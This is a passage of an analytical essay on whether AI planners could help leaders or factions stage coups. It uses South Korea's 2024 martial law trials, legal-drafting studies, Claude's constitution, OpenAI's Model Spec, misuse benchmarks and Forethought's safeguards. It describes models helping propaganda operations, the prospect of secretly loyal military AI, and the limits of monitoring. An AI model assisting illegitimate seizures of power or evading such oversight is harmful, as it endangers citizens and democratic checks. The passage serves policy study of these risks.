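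The best evidence of longer preparation comes from a different trial. In October 2024 the South Korean military sent drones into North Korea. Prosecutors say Yoon wanted to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, and that the scheme failed because the North did not respond militarily. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court agreed that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 because it interpreted the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had.

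If Yoon was looking for a pretext in October, he can't have first thought of martial law in December. The two findings may still be compatible. A president could want martial law for months, and try to create a pretext for it, even if nobody planned the troop deployments until the last two days. But the judges hearing the insurrection appeal will have to decide the question on the evidence in their own case.

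The length of the preparation affects what an AI planner might have changed. If the staff work took two days, Yoon's side was short of time, and software that drafts quickly would have been useful. If preparation took more than a year, they had plenty of time to write a better decree and still produced one that the Supreme Court considered unconstitutional beyond question.

Either way, they lacked an emergency to justify martial law. *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (Yoon Min-sik, 2025) reports that the special counsel also accused Yoon Suk Yeol of trying to manufacture evidence that the opposition had rigged the 2024 parliamentary election. AI might have made such a forgery more convincing, but it couldn't have created a real emergency by making North Korea attack.

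### What the courts punished

In South Korea, the Cabinet must deliberate on martial law before the president declares it. Courts have considered this requirement in several cases, and the results at first seem inconsistent.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year prison sentence. According to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026), he had violated Cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsified the official proclamation to hide this, and then destroyed it. The sentence also covered his use of bodyguards to resist arrest. The false document was presumably easy to write, but it was worthless because it recorded a procedure that had not taken place, and it became evidence against the people who made it.

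Yoon did follow some of the required procedure. Prosecutors say he first called in only six ministers, then summoned more to reach a quorum at Prime Minister Han Duck-soo's suggestion. They charged him with perjury for testifying that he had intended to hold a Cabinet meeting all along. The High Court acquitted him on appeal in September because it thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports. The acquittal became final in November. A court can therefore accept that Yoon wanted a meeting and also find that the ministers had no real chance to deliberate at it.

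In May 2026 the High Court sentenced Han to 15 years, partly for proposing that meeting. The judges said he had sought to give the declaration "a veneer of procedural legitimacy", according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM's sentence*. On 19 November the Supreme Court overturned that part of the ruling by nine votes to three and sent the case back for a new sentence.

The majority thought prosecutors had not proved that Han shared Yoon's purpose before the declaration. He had voiced concerns about the damage to the economy and the country's reputation, and the judges found too little evidence that he knew about the plan to blockade institutions. Choi reports for the news site inews24 that they also worried that imprisoning a minister for proposing a Cabinet meeting would discourage other officials from proposing one in the future.

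The three dissenters replied that in a self-coup the destruction of the constitution looks like ordinary government business. Following proper procedure therefore doesn't show that a minister was doing their duty rather than taking part in the coup.

Both arguments have some force. A meeting lends respectability to a decision the president has already made, but it also gives ministers a chance to object. Some of them did, and Yoon went ahead regardless. All the judges agreed, however, that what Han did afterwards was criminal. He pressed ministers to sign the papers and discussed how to carry out orders to blockade institutions and cut off power and water to media outlets. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) adds that the court upheld his convictions for signing a proclamation after the event to cover up legal flaws, and for having it destroyed.

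In the same judgment, the Supreme Court found for the first time that the events of 3 December amounted to an insurrection. Choi (2026), in *대법, 12·3 계엄 첫 '내란행위' 판단*, reports that the court found no national emergency and no real Cabinet deliberation, while warning against reading the judgment as settling the other defendants' cases.

| What Yoon's side needed | Could a drafter supply it? | What happened |
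|---|---|---|
| A decree and a proclamation | Yes | Both took effect, for about six hours |
| A real emergency | No | The Supreme Court found there was none |
| Cabinet deliberation | No, only a record of it | Yoon's conviction for bypassing it is final |
| Ministers' signatures | No | Han pressed ministers to sign |
| A parliament unable to vote | No | Members got past the troops and voted |

### How well AI drafts law

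Investigators have accused one of Yoon's bodyguards of asking ChatGPT about martial law that evening, but not of using it to write any of these documents. Today's models could write such documents in the right style, but it is less clear how legally sound they would be.

In an early test of legal ability, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, and its testers put its score at about the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, argued that the comparison group included too many people who had failed before. He estimated that, among people who passed, GPT-4 was around the 48th percentile overall and only the 15th on the essays, which are the part closest to drafting.

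In a later trial of legal work, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six tasks with or without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, raised productivity by 34% to 140% on the tasks where it made a clear difference. The gains were especially large for complex work such as writing a persuasive letter. It also deepened the students' analysis but introduced some invented material. Students using a second tool, which looked up real legal sources before answering, invented about as much material as students working without AI.

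Looking up sources doesn't completely solve the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested commercial legal research tools that do this and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. All these systems are at least a year and a half old, and newer ones should do better.

Some AI errors in legal filings aren't caught before they reach a court. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which someone relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. By late 2025 it had more than 500 entries. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and contained no such errors. Many of the entries also come from people who had no lawyer.

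An invented precedent would also do less harm in an emergency decree than in a court filing. The other side in a lawsuit has good reason to look up citations, but a battalion commander who receives a decree late at night is not going to check them, and decrees seldom have any. Errors would matter later if the decree reached judges who were free to rule against it, but by then the outcome might depend on other things.

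Governments already use AI for lawful drafting. In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters and submitted it to the council without saying where it came from. The council passed it unanimously. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, which it expected to speed up lawmaking by 70%. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of federal regulations.

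The Porto Alegre ordinance shows that text written by a machine can become law without anyone noticing. But it became law because the councillors voted for it, and they would presumably have passed the same text if a human had written it.

### Searching a constitution for weaknesses

AI might help a self-coup more by finding legal loopholes than by writing decrees. The idea that a constitution could contain such a loophole predates AI. In 1947, the logician Kurt Gödel was studying for his American citizenship hearing when he became convinced that he had found a way for the United States to legally become a dictatorship. His friend Oskar Morgenstern, who went with him to the hearing, left an account of this but didn't say what the loophole was.

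Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that tax codes and other systems of rules have loopholes, much as software has bugs. Finding them takes patience and attention to detail, so a machine that could read all the rules at once might find far more than accountants and lawyers do. Forethought's worry that AI could help a leader get around checks and balances is a specific case of this argument.

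Scheppele's work on Hungary suggests that such a search might look for rules that each exist in some respectable democracy and seem harmless there, but that remove most checks on power when combined. She calls a state built this way a "Frankenstate". When an official objects to one of the rules, the government answers that another European country has the same one. Wide reading helps in combining provisions from many legal systems, and a language model is trained on more text than any lawyer has read.

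Schneier also saw an obstacle in that a constitution, unlike software, cannot be run to check whether a suspected loophole works. An AI system that reports a loophole is predicting how judges, officials and soldiers will read a clause when someone tries to use it. They may reject a logical reading because they can see what it is meant to achieve.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why this is so in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a legal system ultimately rests on a shared practice among officials, who accept certain tests for what counts as valid law. If officials stop accepting a test, or refuse to apply it to a particular decree, no clause can compel them, because the clause gets its force from the same practice. A decree takes effect because people sign it, publish it and obey it. Brazil's draft decree of 2022 was written in legal language but never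 signed, because two of the three service commanders would not support it.

This reply can be taken too far, because good arguments do influence officials. An AI system's better legal argument adds little where judges owe their jobs to the leader, since a poor one is enough. If judges are independent and parliament can meet, as in South Korea, even an excellent argument is unlikely to succeed when the facts contradict it. Legal skill should matter most between these extremes, where judges and officials are unsure what to do and would welcome a respectable reason to go along.

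A leader in office can usually hire lawyers, so AI helps less with drafting here than it would for a group of captains planning a coup. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary drafted its statutes without it. But lawyers can refuse, resign or leak the plans, and drafting dozens of statutes takes quite a few of them. An AI system would let a much smaller group of loyal lawyers do the work. It would not have given Orbán the two-thirds majority he needed to pass most of his statutes.

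## Safeguards in AI systems and in government

Staff officers can refuse to plan a coup, and lawyers can refuse to draft its decrees. AI developers have been writing rules meant to make their systems refuse such work too. Governments have older defenses, some of which plotters have used against the governments themselves.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. The reasoning resembles Forethought's argument that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help.

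Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable, and is acting openly. A secret military plot plainly fails these tests. A government that weakens its courts by statute, as Hungary's did, is harder to judge, but Anthropic also tells Claude it can value checks and balances the law doesn't require.

Claude's constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a forum post, points out that these hard constraints cover only very extreme cases. A colonel taking over one small country may not qualify, so Claude may have to rely on its own judgement. The post also says it is unclear what Claude should do when the people instructing it are themselves illegitimate. That problem would arise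 after a coup, when the people who had taken over a ministry started using its existing account.

OpenAI's rules are less specific about power. The red lines in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, rule out persecution, mass surveillance and "eroding participation in civic processes", but don't mention coups. A more general rule probably matters more in practice. The model must refuse to help users who reveal an illegal purpose, even if they only want it to improve a plan they have already written.

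OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the document has been reorganized around five values, including minimizing harm and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged. The new edition adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI still relies on rules where Anthropic emphasizes character, and that this difference has, if anything, grown.

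OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this choice. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for an enormous number of people. Lawfare makes a related complaint about Anthropic. A constitution normally limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, and it isn't clear where a company gets the authority to write one.

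Someone has to decide which seizures of power are illegitimate. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 were planning a coup, and a model with a flat rule against helping with coups would have refused to help them. A model that used its judgement might have helped. But most plotters believe that their own government deserves to fall, and a model can rarely check what they tell it. A flat rule would occasionally be wrong, but it would probably do less harm than relying on the judgement of a model that plotters could persuade with a good enough story.

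### Do the models comply?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation. In March 2026 it released a set of tests that checks as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The tests are useful for spotting broad failures, but they can't show much about how the models handle any one kind of request.

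*PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, the people it would affect, or whether the user is a person or an AI agent. These comparisons can show whether a safeguard protects some countries less than others. *PowerBench* cites an earlier study by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models, some of them American, became more favorable toward authoritarian figures when the researchers wrote to them in Mandarin. Developers who test only in English could miss such a difference.

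*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested a related misuse: whether 17 models from 8 providers would help with propaganda operations modeled on more than 2,100 real ones linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. This result is not encouraging, because propaganda is a much more familiar kind of misuse than coup planning and developers have had years to work on it.

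*AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian leanings of their own. All of them agreed substantially with authoritarian statements on psychological questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less in realistic tasks. Models from authoritarian countries did no worse than the others. A model's questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves when given work, and neither the questionnaire results nor the task results show whether it would help plan a coup.

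ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which shows that a rule can work when the user states the purpose openly. However, the refusal didn't stop the campaign.

### The same question from different people

Plotters may not state their purpose, and their questions can be the same ones that other people ask for ordinary reasons. An officer preparing for floods may ask how long a battalion needs to reach the capital. A law student could ask who commands the army when the president is incapacitated, and anybody who reads history could ask why the Turkish coup of 2016 failed. Nearly all the people who ask such questions are harmless, and some work on preventing coups.

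OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to decide whether to refuse by asking users about their intentions. In its shoplifting example, a model should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could learn from the same answer. OpenAI regards that as misuse by a person rather than misbehavior by the AI, and responds by acting against the user's account. Refusing all such requests would withhold a great deal of ordinary knowledge from everyone.

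Military planning involves many difficult cases, and examples can teach a model where to draw the line. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

Companies can also look for patterns across many conversations. Forethought recommends this because some misuse closely resembles lawful work, such as lobbying, and becomes visible only over many sessions. But real plots are very rare. Suppose 10 out of a million planning conversations belong to a plot, and a monitoring system flags 90% of those and only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Reviewers who knew the user's job could dismiss many false alarms, but they could also mistake a staff officer's real plot for ordinary work.

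OpenAI may refer a case to law enforcement if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. But in a self-coup, the police may take orders from the person being reported.

### Who controls the model

A developer can enforce its rules only on systems it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own computers. The developer then can't see how people use the model, fix a fault or close an account, and whoever runs the model decides which rules apply. Open-weight models have benefits, including for researchers who test safeguards, but a refusal by a company's chatbot protects less when people can run a similar model themselves.

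Government versions raise a different problem, because the people with access to them include heads of state and military officials, whom Forethought considers among the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Anthropic wrote its constitution for the models it offers to the general public, and notes that some specialized models don't fully fit it. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when working with classified material, because intelligence analysts need help with such material.

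### Forethought's proposals and the objections

Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone break it, including in a military coup. It concedes that the law is often unclear, and finds fault with each of the obvious ways for an AI system to interpret it:

- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule. This gives the writers too much power, because they may have intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
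- It could predict how an official committee would rule. The committee could then stage a coup itself. If a supreme court claimed all the powers of government, soldiers would probably ignore it, but an AI system trained to defer to the court would not.
- It could read the text for itself, in which case it might accept a loophole that no one had anticipated.

Forethought proposes testing both the rules and the models on an enormous number of edge cases, including absurd ones. That should help, but South Korea shows how hard even a well-documented case can be. Nearly two years after martial law, the Supreme Court justices still disagreed about the prime minister's proposal to hold a Cabinet meeting, whereas an AI system in his office would have had to judge the proposal that evening.

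Requiring AI systems to follow the law also can't stop a leader who changes the law first. Forethought therefore adds that an AI system in government should serve the official purpose of its institution, never the private or political interests of the people running it. This rule would cover more of what happened in Hungary, though every government believes its program serves the public.

A second proposal is to keep logs of how people use powerful AI and have several independent parties review them. Forethought would go further and set up AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI, however, doesn't want its models to report users on their own initiative, and Anthropic takes much the same view for now. They have good reason to be cautious, since a false accusation of plotting a coup could get someone killed in some countries. A developer could still openly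 build in such alerts and have human reviewers check them first. The logs also need protection, because a president who could read the opposition's conversations with its AI adviser would have a powerful tool for staying in office.

Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal systems couldn't carry out a coup alone. This makes sense for robot soldiers, because a plotter may need most of them to obey. It helps much less against AI-assisted planning, where a plotter needs only one good adviser, so protection depends on the supplier with the weakest rules.

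The fourth proposal, to share strategic planning abilities widely and preferably with the public, is the most debatable. It would let parliament, auditors and journalists work out what the president's office is likely to do next and expose it. Nobody outside that office could do this if it alone had those abilities.

Forethought considers it unlikely that sharing these abilities would cause a catastrophe. Its assessment is mainly about leaders, but a widely available planner would help discontented captains more than generals. Sharing may therefore make a self-coup in a powerful country less likely but lead to more attempts by small factions elsewhere. Sharing still looks worthwhile, because those factions would usually fail for lack of support, while a leader with a monopoly on superhuman strategy might not. But the people harmed by the additional attempts live in countries where coups are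 already common, and few of them would have a say in whether the abilities are shared.

All of these measures have drawbacks. Forethought accepts that overly cautious rules would make AI less productive, and that this gives a power-seeking leader a respectable excuse to remove them. It hopes that other powerful people would resist, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would try only if they were handed an easy chance. Forethought also correctly argues that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, but a government can put the supplier under great pressure. In February 2026 the US Department of War insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

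### Coup-proofing and its costs

Coup-proofing is what a government does to make a coup against it harder, and it can work whether a person or an AI system wrote the plotters' plan. Quinlivan's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria describes the usual methods. Rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own community, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

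The political scientist Erica De Bruin examined the second of these methods, counterbalancing, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). De Bruin collected data on presidential guards, militarized police and other forces outside the regular army's command in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed in countries with such forces. A rival force has its own commanders and interests, so plotters in the army can't count on military discipline to make it join them. If it resists, other officers can see that the coup may fail.

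However, De Bruin found no good evidence that rival forces deter coup attempts. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt the following year, because regular officers saw it as a threat to their budgets and standing. In Ghana, the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966 listed his favored guard regiment among their grievances, and they defeated the regiment when it fought back on the morning of the coup.

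Rival forces can also turn a coup into a war. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as protection against his own army. In April 2019 their commander joined the generals who removed Bashir, and four years later the army and the Rapid Support Forces began fighting each other across the country.

Coup-proofing also tends to make armies worse at fighting. Units that rarely train together, under officers the ruler chose for loyalty, struggle with complex operations. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge shows that Iraqi units fought better against Iran after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these restrictions in 1986. Because the army was otherwise much the same, this is better evidence than a comparison between countries.

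De Bruin's results suggest that a government worried about AI-assisted plots would take a risk in the short run if it created another guard force right away. The new force could anger existing officers, which is a known danger, while the danger from AI is still uncertain.

### AI in emergency planning

Governments also prepare for coups, wars and disasters by writing emergency plans, including continuity-of-government plans for keeping the state working. No government appears to have announced that AI writes its continuity plan, but such plans are usually secret. The documented uses are more modest, such as a 2024 pilot in which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used generative AI to draft parts of local governments' plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. The AI worked from public sources, and local officials could then adapt the drafts.

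Other projects use AI to look for a state's weak points, mostly in software. The American cybersecurity agency CISA tested AI tools for finding flaws in government systems in 2024 and reported that the improvement was sometimes negligible given the time analysts spent learning to use them. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found most of the flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, as well as 18 real ones.

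A government could ask similar questions about its institutions, such as whether one official could order troops into the capital without anyone checking. Forethought encourages this kind of defensive use, provided that several independent parties monitor it. As with software, the list of weaknesses would help attackers as well as defenders. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days, but closing a gap in a constitution may take years, and the list would stay dangerous until then.

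### When plotters use the government's own plan

Valkyrie is the best-known case of plotters using a government's emergency plan. The German army wrote the plan during the Second World War to put down unrest at home, such as a revolt by the millions of foreign forced laborers, and Hitler approved it. It relied on the Replacement Army, which trained recruits inside Germany. General Friedrich Olbricht, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and other resistance officers revised the plan so that the same troops would take control of the country from the Nazi party and the SS.

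On 20 July 1944 Stauffenberg left a bomb in Hitler's headquarters and flew back to Berlin. The conspirators sent orders announcing that Hitler was dead and that party leaders were trying to seize power, so soldiers who obeyed would believe they were stopping a coup. In Paris, the army arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and the security police. But Hitler had survived. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army and had the authority to start the plan, learned this by telephone and refused to join. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion was sealing off the government district in Berlin, went to see Joseph Goebbels, who put him on the phone with Hitler. Remer recognized the voice and turned his troops against the plotters.

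The Greek colonels who seized power on 21 April 1967 are said to have done something similar with Prometheus, the army's contingency plan for a communist uprising or a war with a communist neighbor. By the usual account, the plotters got the chief of the army staff to activate the plan, and many units moved because they had received what looked like a valid order. The new rulers also issued a decree in the king's name that he had not signed. Accounts differ on how much of the coup followed the plan, and the colonels had prepared for years in other ways. Still, a small faction gained much of the authority of a chain-of-command coup.

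In both cases the plan was valuable to the plotters mainly because soldiers had agreed in advance to obey it. An AI system could write a better plan than the one in Olbricht's safe, but it couldn't give the plan that authority. A lawful government would do so by adopting an AI-written plan, which would then be far more useful to a plotter than anything the same system could have written for a group of captains.

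### Who should see the plans

Some countries let legislators see the government's emergency plans. Germany's constitution requires the government to inform a joint committee of 48 members from both houses of parliament about its plans for a state of defense. In the United States, presidents since Eisenhower have kept draft emergency orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, that Congress has not been able to review. A 2020 Senate bill would have required presidents to disclose them to Congress, but it didn't pass.

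A case in South Korea shows what outside review of military plans might catch. In 2017 a military intelligence command prepared papers on declaring martial law that included ways to stop parliament from voting to lift it. The command's defenders called the papers an ordinary contingency study. The public learned of them only in July 2018, and the government then abolished the command. A legislator who had seen the papers in 2017 would have been very unlikely to approve the measures for blocking the vote.

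A reasonable division of the work for plans that AI helps to write might be:

| Task | Who could do it | What they would check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | A committee of legislators from all main parties | Whether parliament and the courts can still meet |
| Approving it | The cabinet and that committee together | Who can set it off, and when it expires |
| Auditing the AI's part | An independent office with the drafting logs and another supplier's AI | What the drafters asked for, and how the plan could be misused |
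| Acting on it | Commanders who receive the order | Whether it came from someone entitled to give it |

Remer's telephone call is the best argument for the last row. It saved an appalling government, but a lawful one needs the same protection. Soldiers in Athens had no comparable way to check what their king had signed. Auditors would want the logs because a finished plan may look harmless even when the requests behind it do not. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a few dozen vetted legislators seem a tolerable risk, particularly if the public version sets out the legal powers and omits troop movements.

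Leaders are the hardest people to guard against, because they can present almost any measure as protection from a coup. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by emergency decree, including thousands of judges and many teachers who had no military role. The earlier Sledgehammer trials had removed officers over an alleged plot that the courts later rejected. AI could make such purges easier by ranking officials according to their supposed disloyalty or by producing a long, convincing report on a conspiracy that doesn't exist.

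A presidential guard strong enough to stop the army from overthrowing the president can also stop a court from removing the president. South Korea's Presidential Security Service, which exists to protect the head of state, obstructed Yoon's arrest. Counterbalancing doesn't prevent this if every rival force answers to the same person. Forethought proposes that no single official, including the head of state, should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that major orders should need several people's approval. The same rule would suit guards and emergency plans that don't involve AI. If a president wants a guard for protection from the generals but objects to sharing control of it, parliament has a reason not to fund it.
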